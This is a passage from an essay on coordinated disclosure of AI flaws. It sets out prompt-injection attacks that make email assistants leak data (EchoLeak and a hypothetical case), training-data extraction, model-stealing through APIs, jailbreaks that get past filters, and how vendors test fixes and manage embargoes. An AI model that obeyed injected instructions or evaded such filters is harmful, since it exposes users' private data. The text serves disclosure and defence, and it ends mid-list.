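The finder may exaggerate the harm and the vendor may play it down, so evidence works better than strong wording. Lind could show that the assistant leaks whole messages, using only her own test accounts, and record how many attempts she made. If she still disagrees with the rating, she can request one re-review from Microsoft within 30 days, and the second decision is final.

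Google adjusts payments for the quality of the report, paying 1.5 times the standard reward for an exceptional one, which includes an analysis of the root cause and a proposed fix or effective mitigation. This multiplier can raise the top base reward in Google's AI bounty from $20,000 to $30,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports. A researcher can realistically find the root cause when the fault lies in code she can read or test closely, but this is much harder when the fault may lie in the training of a model she can reach only through a chat window.

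### Dates, details, credit and CVEs

Once Tarn acknowledges the flaw, Lind and Tarn have to agree on a publication date. Lind might propose the conventional 90 days, and Tarn might ask for 150 because it depends on the model's developer for part of the repair, which Lind can't verify from outside. She could reasonably give Tarn another 30 days if it has switched off automatic sending by day 90. If Tarn offers neither a temporary protection nor a credible plan, the extra time probably protects Tarn more than its users.

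Vendors can set different publication dates for different details of a flaw. Microsoft lets bounty participants publish a high-level description once it has fixed the flaw, but they must wait another 30 days to publish detailed exploit code or anything else that would make attacks easier. The delay does little for a hosted assistant's own customers, who already have the fix, but it could protect users of rival assistants with the same weakness if someone has told those vendors about it.

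Finders often want credit, especially if they work for themselves or sell security services. OpenAI will name the finder in an advisory on request, by real name or alias. Microsoft does not guarantee credit in its terms, but its *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) offers recognition on a public leaderboard even for flaws that earn no bounty. Credit costs the vendor almost nothing, and refusing it can easily annoy someone who may find the next flaw.

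A CVE is harder to get for an AI service. OpenAI can issue CVEs for its own products, and generally does so for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. This is understandable if a CVE's only purpose is to tell customers to install something, but customers may also want to know whether an assistant could have leaked their data last month. For Lind, an agreed statement from Tarn confirming the flaw and its dates would be a useful substitute for a CVE.

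### What each side can offer or withhold

Lind's main leverage is that she can publish. She can also bring in a coordinator, which makes it harder for Tarn to dismiss her as a crank. Tarn controls the repair, the bounty and usually the official severity rating. It also has the logs needed to tell whether anyone exploited the flaw. Lind might accept a later publication date if Tarn firmly commits to publishing what it finds in those logs.

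Safe harbour makes it less risky for Lind to test and report, but only if she follows Tarn's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all prohibit threats or extortion. Under Microsoft's rules, Lind could not say "pay me or I will publish", but she could still publish if she followed its disclosure policy. This distinction protects honest finders reasonably well, but a researcher who mentions a bounty and a publication date in the same email should still word it carefully.

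Safe harbour also covers less than it may seem. GitHub warns researchers that its safe-harbour promise cannot bind third parties. If Lind's tests on Tarn's assistant touched the model developer's systems, the developer might still be able to object, even with Tarn's permission. Bugcrowd distinguishes full from partial safe harbour in its listings, which gives finders a quick first check. In the study of 264 vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour section, compared with 18% of the others. This may be mostly because companies with more developed policies are also more likely to mention AI.

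Accepting a bounty usually means giving up some control over publication. Under Microsoft's current terms, which are unusually explicit, a finder who sets a deadline for the fix at any stage loses the bounty. Lind's ordinary 90-day notice could therefore cost her $12,000 if Microsoft would otherwise have rated the flaw critical and paid in full. She could still set the deadline, but a researcher who lives on bounties would find that difficult. This weakens the pressure that deadlines are meant to put on slow vendors.

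Confidentiality terms can bind a researcher even when the vendor pays nothing. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, every submission is confidential by default, and the researcher may publish only if the programme's owner consents. These rules also cover duplicates and reports that the owner rejects as out of scope, though individual programmes can set different rules. A researcher could therefore submit a jailbreak, be told that it is not a vulnerability, and still need the owner's consent to publish it. Bugcrowd tells researchers who want to keep the right to disclose out-of-scope flaws to report them directly to the programme's owner.

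These restrictions have annoyed researchers for years. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, TechTarget noted that non-disclosure agreements deny researchers credit and let vendors fix flaws without telling the public. The vendors' best answer is that bounties pay for work researchers might otherwise do for nothing or sell elsewhere, and that some secrecy is necessary before a fix. This justifies a temporary restriction, but is a much weaker case for one that lasts after the fix or covers a report the vendor has rejected.

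Jailbreak contests can restrict disclosure even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because a published prompt might help someone misuse other models too. But a blanket agreement also covers harmless facts, such as how many testers succeeded and how long the repair took, which OpenAI could release without the prompt.

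Lind should read the terms before submitting anything. A bounty is probably worth the restrictions if she mainly wants money. If she mainly wants to warn users, she may do better to report directly or through a coordinator, but she should check that the vendor's safe harbour still covers her.

### EchoLeak, from report to publication

A real case similar to Lind's ended fairly well. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security tools for AI products, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a customer's emails and documents. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, let an outsider use an email to make the assistant leak sensitive data without the victim clicking anything.

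| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 11 June 2025 | Aim publishes its research |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the report to January and the fix to May, without exact days, so Microsoft took between 90 and 150 days to complete the fix. Aim published 131 to 161 days after its report. If Aim had insisted on 90 days, it would have published no later than 1 May, almost certainly exposing users to a public, unfixed flaw for some time. A deadline might also have made Microsoft work faster, but that can't be determined from the dates alone.

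Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and there was no patch gap. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Microsoft was well placed to check because it runs the service, but customers had little way to verify the claim themselves.

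Aim's and Microsoft's public accounts agreed on the flaw's severity. Aim gave SC Media a score of 9.3 out of 10, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported the same score along with Microsoft's "critical" rating. Aim presented the flaw as the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, which was good publicity for a company in its business, while Microsoft described it as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These descriptions are compatible, because a flaw can be both a variant of an old attack and an unusually serious example of it.

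Microsoft also publicly thanked Aim, and the flaw received a CVE, CVE-2025-32711, although it was in a hosted service. The GCVE copy of the record names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, gives no version number and links to Aim's account. Without a version number, customers cannot tell from the record exactly when their assistant became safe. The record does give security teams a name for the flaw and a reason to ask Microsoft about the months before the fix. Under OpenAI's general rule for flaws on its own servers, a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not have received a CVE.

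## What counts as a fix when the flaw is in a model?

People who set disclosure deadlines usually assume that the vendor can produce a patch and that everyone can tell when it has. Spring and colleagues follow the usual definition of a fix, which is either installing a patch that removes the vulnerable code or retiring the vulnerable system. Tarn's assistant leaks mail mainly by following instructions from strangers. That tendency comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can say which of them to delete, so Tarn can't simply remove bad code.

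By day 90, Tarn may have stopped Lind's exact email from working, but not a reworded one. That counts as a fix if the deadline was for stopping the attack she reported, but not if it was for removing the weakness behind it.

### Training data extracted from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an odd kind of prompt made GPT-3.5, a model used in ChatGPT, stop replying conversationally and print memorised passages. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Automated tools later flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of about 15,000 outputs.

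| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | The researchers notice the odd behaviour |
| 31 July | They find that some of the output matches a public training dataset |
| 30 August | They send OpenAI a draft of their paper |
| 28 November | They publish, after 90 days |
| 24 January 2024 | Engineers at Dropbox report a variation that still works |
| 29 January | Dropbox sees that OpenAI now blocks the variation |
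| 19 March | Dropbox publishes with OpenAI's agreement |

In early August, several other people had independently found the same trick, and at least one had posted about it publicly, but they did not realise that the output was training data.

OpenAI responded with a filter that refused prompts of the reported kind. In Dropbox's account, *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) say in one place that OpenAI was filtering by the time the paper came out and in another that the filtering began afterwards, so it is unclear whether users were protected on publication day. When The Decoder covered the paper in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, its reporter could not get stray text through OpenAI's own interface. He could still get it from GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud, but he could not confirm that it was training data.

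The researchers' web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. In ChatGPT, the vulnerability was that the model had memorised text and that an unusual prompt could make it depart from its trained behaviour. Blocking one kind of prompt was easy but addressed neither problem.

Dropbox's variation worked on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. OpenAI had asked for 90 days before publication, but it blocked the variation within five days and let Dropbox publish after 55. OpenAI responded quickly and cooperatively, but its remedy was again a filter.

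Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, reported that OpenAI had patched the original attack but that the general problem remained. They also recovered training text through OpenAI's service for customising models, and thought this route would be harder to close without significantly changing the service. Google's Gemini, released after the first paper, also output training text in rare cases.

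In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a different method on models from four companies. In one run they recovered 95.8% of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments they recovered no more than 10% of a book. They told the companies on 9 September 2025, and 90 days later their method still worked on some of the systems.

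By then more than two years had passed since the first report to OpenAI, long enough for nine 90-day disclosure windows. If the researchers had agreed in 2023 to wait until models stopped leaking memorised text, they would still have been waiting.

### Part of a model recovered through its interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could work out the final layer of some commercial models from the models' answers. This layer is a small part of a model, but it reveals the model's internal width, which companies often keep secret. Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models. The researchers estimated that it would cost about $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5 and $8,000 for another, but they did not extract those layers.

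They had OpenAI's permission for these tests and deleted the data afterwards. They published the widths of models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at the company's request. They also warned companies that were not vulnerable to this attack but might be vulnerable to a variation of it.

The accompanying web post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the notices went out in December 2023. After 90 days Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to combine two optional settings that developers used to steer and inspect a model's choice of words. The researchers published only after both companies had made these changes.

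The changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack was about ten times cheaper with both settings than with one, so an attack that had cost $2,000 might now cost $20,000. That would put off a curious student but probably not a rival company. A more thorough defence might have taken longer, and waiting for it would have been risky because another research team had already found the same flaw independently. Anthropic had never offered the setting that the attack depended on, and its models were not vulnerable.

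Researchers have continued to study what information interfaces leak. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines the theory using simplified language models. Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) describes a paper in which researchers recovered models' hidden reasoning through the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was a different flaw, but it shows that closing one leak gives little assurance that others are closed.

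### Comparing the remedies

A vendor usually has four kinds of remedy for a flaw in a model. The speeds below are rough.

| Remedy | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Days | Known attacks and close variations | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Changed instruction | Hours | Some attacks, unreliably | May make the model refuse ordinary tasks |
| Restricted feature or permission | Days to months | One kind of harm, however the attacker words the prompt | Customers lose something they use |
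| Retraining | Weeks to months | A wider range of attacks, unevenly | May change unrelated behaviour |

Tarn could start with a filter that holds back incoming mail resembling Lind's. If the assistant reads a million harmless messages a day and the filter wrongly stops 0.1% of them, customers lose 1,000 messages a day. A looser filter would stop fewer of these but let more attacks through.

Tarn could also instruct the model to treat incoming mail as information and never as a command. This takes almost no effort, but the model receives both Tarn's instruction and the attacker's as text, and may follow the attacker's.

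Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything is a much stronger fix, because it limits the damage even when an attacker fools the model. But it makes the assistant slower to use, and some people will approve every request out of habit. OpenAI chose a milder restriction in December 2023 for a flaw that let ChatGPT leak data when it displayed images from outside sites. According to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023), the company began checking whether each image was safe to display instead of blocking all outside images. This kept a useful feature, but data could still leak if the check approved an unsafe image.

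Restrictions also had drawbacks in the model-stealing case. Carlini and colleagues considered adding random noise to the model's scores, which could make the model less useful, and limiting certain queries, which would require the vendor to track all its customers' queries. They also tested a way to make a model look wider than it is.

Retraining comes closest to changing the cause, but it can hide a weakness without removing it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.08% of the output from the ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5 was copied from training data. After they customised the model with 1,000 examples, the figure rose to 16.87%. The original chat training had made the model less likely to reproduce the text but had not removed it from the model.

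These remedies work best together. Tarn can restrict sending within days and ask the model's developer to retrain over the following months. If a filter stops 90% of attacks and the retrained model resists 90% of the rest, only 1% succeed. This assumes the layers fail independently, but an attacker will look for wording that gets past both.

### Hosted models and released weights

The vendor of a hosted model can apply any of these remedies for all its users at once if it controls every place where the model runs. The Decoder's test suggests that vendors don't always have this control, since the same model behaved differently on OpenAI's and Microsoft's services. A finder should therefore ask which services the vendor has changed and test each one if she can.

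A vendor can also retire a hosted model, which counts as a fix under Spring and colleagues' definition. During the 90-day window for the book extraction, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. They did not say that their report was the reason. Withdrawing a model removes its flaws from the service, but customers who built products around it have to move to another model, which may have the same weakness.

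Released weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download. The developer can release a safer version, but it cannot recall the old copies, make anyone replace them or force users to run a filter. Users can also retrain the model themselves. When Nasr and colleagues customised the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the share of its output that was copied rose from zero to 1.44%.

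*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports extraction rates of up to 18.8% for a chat version of Llama 3, another Meta model with released weights. Meta could use that finding to improve its next model, but people who had already downloaded this one would have to protect themselves.

A long disclosure window achieves less when a model's weights have been released, because the old version stays in use even if a new one fixes the flaw completely. The time is better used to prepare filters and advice for the people who run the model, although warning them also creates problems.

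### How many failed attacks make a fix?

Suppose an attack succeeded in 40 of 100 trials before Tarn's change and in none of 100 afterwards. Tarn has clearly made progress, but the attack may still work. An attack with a 3% success rate, like Lind's, would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the email to 10,000 users would expect about 300 successes.

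When every trial fails, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Tarn would need about 300 failures to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. These limits apply only to the wording, model version and settings that Tarn tested, and only if the trials are independent.

A prompt's wording can greatly affect how well an attack works. For one attack, Nasr and colleagues found that changing a single word in the prompt changed the amount of recovered training text by a factor of more than 164. If a tester chose a wording that worked 0.1% of the time, 100 attempts in a row would have a 90% chance of all failing. A wording 164 times as effective would work about once in six attempts.

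Spreading trials over many wordings is therefore better than repeating one. If 5% of possible wordings work half the time and the others never work, testing one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 95% chance of missing the flaw, while testing 100 different wordings once each has an 8% chance.

Even 100 trials can be too few. Ahmed and colleagues automatically made random changes to a request until the model complied. For the Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first complied on the 258th attempt and GPT-4.1 on the 5,179th. If those counts reflect typical success rates, 100 trials would have found nothing 68% of the time for Claude and 98% of the time for GPT-4.1. Each count comes from a single run, so the real rates could be quite different. But a program can make 5,000 attempts cheaply, so a vendor should test at least as hard as an attacker could.

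A useful report of a fix would state how many wordings of the attack were tested, how many times each was tried and how many attempts succeeded, along with the model version and the date. It should also give the share of harmless requests that the fix blocks, since a model that refused everything would pass any attack test.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a process for judging such claims, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. It keeps the private report and the vendor's chance to respond, and adds four things to CVD:

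- The vendor publishes a detailed model card, a document that says what the system is for and what its known limits are. A flaw is a departure from this card, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another.
- The card expands to cover uses that become common, even if the vendor did not plan for them. The vendor would set the threshold in advance, for example as a share of users.
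- If the vendor rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder.
- Software checks the finder's examples automatically and repeats the test on later versions, because a flaw can return after an update.

Automatic retesting is probably the most useful addition for attacks like Lind's, because Tarn could pass every test in March and bring the flaw back in April by switching to a newer model.

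Cattell and colleagues say that reports about models must meet a threshold of statistical validity, but they do not set the same threshold for every case. Some behaviour is unacceptable even once, while other errors matter only in large numbers. A finder may submit a single example, and the vendor can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.

The model card can supply the threshold. One sample card specifies that a malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. If a finder tests 1,000 such files and the detector misses 108, that is weak evidence of a flaw, because a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would miss at least that many about one time in five. Missing 150 would be very strong evidence, provided the finder had not picked unusually difficult files. The panel would have to judge whether the sample was fair.

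This approach gives the vendor a lot of power because the vendor writes the card. It can put reports about a weakness out of scope by listing the weakness as a known limit that it does not expect to resolve within a year. If the card is very short, the panel has little to enforce. Expanding the card to cover common uses helps somewhat, but only if someone other than the vendor can insist on it.

The proposal also extends disclosure well beyond security, to problems such as social bias. Security teams know how to check whether an outsider can read private mail, but they may have no expertise in judging whether an image generator represents professions fairly. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a report of bias may rest on a biased sample, and that some people will submit reports to serve a political agenda. Large numbers of disputed reports could delay work on urgent attacks. The researchers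 expect finders and vendors to settle most cases without the panel, and they planned to test the process at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference.

The broader scope is reasonable for deciding which reports to accept, but not which to keep private. Secrecy makes sense when publication would help attackers. Publishing evidence that a hiring model rejects qualified women gives attackers almost nothing, while applicants benefit from hearing about it soon. The vendor should get time to check the statistics, but the case for keeping the finding private for 90 days is weak. The case for delay is much stronger for a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, even though many vendors do not classify it as a security flaw.

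### When should the window end?

The simplest endpoint is a fixed date. Everyone knows it in advance, and the vendor cannot postpone it by arguing about whether the flaw is fixed. Silvanovich says that question had become so hard to manage that Project Zero no longer makes its deadlines depend on the answer. But users may still be exposed on that date, and a vendor may rush out a narrow filter to have something to announce.

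A disclosure window could instead end when a mitigation passes a test. Lind and Tarn might agree that the attack must fail in all 20 attempts with each of 50 wordings, and that the filter may block only a limited number of ordinary emails. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the average success rate for wordings like these is below about 0.3%. Lind should keep some of the wordings secret until the test, or Tarn could block just the ones it has seen. This test measures what users care about, but without a final date, Tarn could keep failing it and prevent Lind from ever publishing.

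The third option is to publish on time and hold back some details. Lind could describe the harm, the affected products, the test results and how users can protect themselves, without releasing her emails. Carlini and colleagues withheld the GPT-3.5 widths, and readers lost little. Withholding details is harder when the attack is simple. The ChatGPT attack was so short that almost any useful description would have revealed it.

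For a hosted model, the best arrangement is probably a fixed date and a test. If Tarn passes early, Lind can publish early. If it fails, she publishes a warning on the agreed date and keeps the working emails private for perhaps another 30 days. For released weights, the test can show whether a new version or a recommended filter works, but people who use neither remain unprotected, so the fixed date matters more.

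Any period of withholding details should also have an end date, because other researchers need the details to check the fix. Breitenbach and Wood built on the published ChatGPT research to find the gap in OpenAI's filter, and OpenAI closed that gap within five days of hearing about it.

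## Who should be told before the public?

Lind's report concerns four companies: Tarn, two rivals whose assistants use the same model, and the developer that rents the model to Tarn. Each could protect its users sooner if it knew about the flaw, but could also leak the details. Cloud hosts, security firms and governments have nothing to repair, but they could help block attacks if they were told. They could also leak the details.

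A jailbreak that works on many models can affect many companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports to competitors, although members of the Frontier Model Forum now exchange some jailbreaks privately. The finder usually has to contact every developer herself, and any developer she misses stays exposed.

### Coordinating several vendors

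Lind first has to work out whose products have the flaw. She can try her attack on the rivals' assistants, if their rules allow it. The model's developer can find other products more easily because it knows which companies rent the model, though it may not know which of them let the model send mail.

Her report should state which version of the model she tested and how she accessed it. People can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, such as Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need both details to repair a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

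Ordinary software can reach users through even more intermediaries. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language, fixed two flaws that could let outsiders run code on a server. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, according to Poireault (2026), *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The project publishes source code, as Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, and most people install a version that somebody else has packaged. The fix therefore had to go through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of ready-made server images. A model with released weights spreads in a similar way, because people retrain it and publish the result under a new name.

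The next step is to choose a coordinator. CERT/CC suits Lind's case because it sells no competing assistant and already has contacts at many vendors. For PHP, the project's maintainers led the fixes and the release. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz, which had both reported ways to exploit the flaws, contacted large cloud hosts that the maintainers had no direct contact with. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company as leading the wider coalition. A well-connected AI developer can be a good coordinator for a flaw in open-source software, but a poor one for a jailbreak that works on its rivals' chatbots, because it would get early details of the rivals' weaknesses.

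Contacts are much easier to collect before an emergency. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes a setup step for creating an embargo list of organisations to warn early.

The coordinator then proposes a common date, which is harder to meet with each added vendor. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready by day 45, the chance that all are ready by then is about 66% for the four companies in Lind's case, but only 35% for ten companies. Waiting for the slowest could take months, so the coordinator should also set a latest date that no single vendor can postpone.

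It's risky to set the exact release date too early, because the flaw may turn out to be larger than the first report suggests. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first urgent reports to 11 August, when OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same root cause. On 24 August Wiz reported another way to exploit it, and on 18 September OpenAI reported more. The fixes came out on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports. A release in early September would have helped users only if it also blocked the methods OpenAI had not yet reported.

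### When one vendor is ready early

Some vendors will finish their fixes before the others. Because Tarn hosts its assistant, it could start requiring approval for outgoing mail without announcing anything, and most customers would see only a new button. Its rivals might guess the reason, but they would learn much less from the button than from a published code change. The parties can therefore let hosted vendors make such changes early and still publish the explanation together.

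Open-source software rarely allows this, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. The PHP project had planned to release its fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software images, had received the details early and published fixed versions at 07:41. It made them available to everyone, including non-customers.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company released early because it had easily found the flaw on its own, much was already public after a leak, and other security vendors had reported attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the reports described people probing for the flaw, not successful attacks, and that Chainguard had decided without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc said he notified the disclosure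 group immediately.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, while the Foundation said its security team had identified no working exploits by the time of release. These accounts may be compatible. Barnes argues that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

Lorenc's first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on the disputed reports. If Chainguard could find the flaw easily, attackers could too. But Chainguard had known this since 16 October, so it had several days to ask the group to bring the date forward for everyone. Its early release protected people who installed its images, while distributors that had kept to the agreed time were still packaging fixes.

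The PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if details leaked or evidence of active exploitation appeared. An embargo agreement should say whether recipients have the same right, who judges the evidence and how much notice recipients must give. For example, any member might be allowed to release three hours after showing the coordinator evidence of a successful attack. Failed attempts would lead to an urgent discussion but would not automatically end the embargo.

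### One report for many recipients

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and co-authors proposed a more permanent arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted standard reports for AI flaws, rules for researchers, and safe harbour for those who follow the rules. They also called for a disclosure coordination centre to send each report to everyone it concerns, so that someone who discovers a jailbreak affecting five developers would not have to find a contact at each one.

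The 2026 project FLARE-AI turns part of this proposal into working software. Its developers surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's.

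Reporting one flaw to several organizations therefore takes a lot of work. By the survey's count, a finder who reported to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE would have to complete 63 to 66 required fields, many of them for the same information. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and stops the normal submission, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

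The finder can download the finished report and handle it herself, or send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If she names a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer and other relevant organisations to the list of recipients. Recipients get the report in a format that their systems can process automatically. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

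A standard report does not settle when to publish, however. Of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first. A finder who sends one report to 20 organisations should at least include the proposed publication date and a coordinator's contact details, or the recipients may each make different plans.

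The software also makes it easy to tell too many people. Its suggested list of recipients may suit a report about a biased hiring model, where wide notice does little harm, but be too broad for a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions. The finder could send the jailbreak report to the developers and one coordinator first, then to the public databases after publication.

There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. Researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording and the addition of "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that large companies will connect their systems to it more easily than small ones, and that most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

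Some of the necessary institutions already exist. In *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), CERT/CC staff describe their own experience. Longpre and colleagues, citing that paper, say software coordinators have begun to include AI flaws in their existing work. But the AI researchers they spoke to knew even less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than about the developers' own reporting channels. Connecting those researchers to an existing coordinator would probably help sooner than building a new centre.

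### Two CERT/CC cases from 2025

CERT/CC has already coordinated reports of jailbreaks. In January 2025 it published a note about one that worked on ChatGPT. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that the finder, David Kuszmar, could not get a response from OpenAI until CERT/CC contacted the company for him. Only one vendor was involved, so CERT/CC helped mainly by reaching the right people.

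In April CERT/CC published another note, about two jailbreak techniques that worked on chatbots from several vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A joint note was better here because a vendor publishing alone would have alerted attackers to a weakness in its rivals' products, and readers might have thought that only that vendor's chatbot was at risk.

These notes are less useful for telling users when they are safe, because each chatbot vendor may add filters at a different time and change them the next week. A coordinator could ask every vendor for the same kind of dated test result.

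### How each recipient adds risk

Suppose each organisation that receives a private report has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten recipients it is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%. Adermann said close to 100 vendors were working to the PHP embargo.

Telling organisations in stages makes a leak less likely. Suppose the 1% applies to a 60-day embargo and a recipient that knows for less time is proportionately less likely to leak. If ten organisations know for all 60 days and another 90 know only for the last seven, the chance of a leak is about 19%, compared with 63% if all 100 know for the full 60 days.

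Telling another organisation may still be worth the risk if it protects enough people. When 50 organisations already know, adding one more raises the chance of a leak by about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose a leak would expose every user for 20 days, and leaving this organisation out would expose its own users for 10 days after publication. Including it would be worthwhile if it served more than about 1.2% of all users. A large cloud host would easily exceed that share, but a small consultancy probably wouldn't.

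In practice, some recipients are more likely to disclose the report than others, and their chances of doing so can be linked. An organisation that gives the report to 200 employees is riskier than one that gives it to three, and one law might oblige several recipients to tell the same government. An organisation that has leaked before should also have to explain what it has changed.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security firms details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can prepare protections for their customers. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from the programme had helped Chinese hackers exploit flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, before the flaws were fully patched. The timing made a leak plausible, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them another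 way.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted what it sends to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would now get a written description at the same time as the patch, instead of working demonstration code.

This was a reasonable precaution even without proof of a leak. But a security firm that gets its description on patch day has no head start, so its customers may wait longer for protection. Withholding only the code would have been a milder step, though it offers less safety than it once did if AI tools can write the code from a description.

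### What defenders can do before a fix

Defenders can sometimes start protecting people without a fix. Before the PHP release, the maintainers worked with Cloudflare and other firms that filter traffic to websites, so that the filters could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Attackers could study TippingPoint's filters in 2007 because customers installed them. A filter on Cloudflare's own servers is harder to study, although attackers can still send requests and see which ones it blocks.

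With a hosted AI model, telling the developer could similarly replace telling dozens of other recipients. If Lind does so, the developer may be able to filter hostile mail for Tarn, both rivals and every other customer without sending any of them the text. It could also search its logs for earlier attacks, if its agreements with customers allow this.

She and the coordinator could divide the information as follows:

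| Recipient | What it can do early | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Search logs, add a filter, start retraining | The full report, including the hostile text |
| Makers of rival assistants | Require approval before sending mail | The harm and the permission involved |
| Email security firms | Hold back suspicious messages | A detection rule and a few protected samples |
| Government response teams | Prepare public advice | The products, the severity and the planned date |

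The rival companies might object that they can't test a repair without the text. The coordinator could let them run tests through the developer's system, or send them the text a few days before publication.

The public can be warned early too, with even less detail. Google's Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it published the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withheld the technical details. Companies that build on the product then knew to expect a fix, and customers could see whether a vendor was taking a long time.

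PHP users got a similar warning, but only after a leak made it necessary. According to Poireault, the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity authorities told organisations to prepare to patch immediately, and the EU team suggested isolating any applications they could not patch at once. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on release day. A warning without details can prompt people to act, but few organisations could shut down their websites every week.

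### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used the PHP response to propose a general process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

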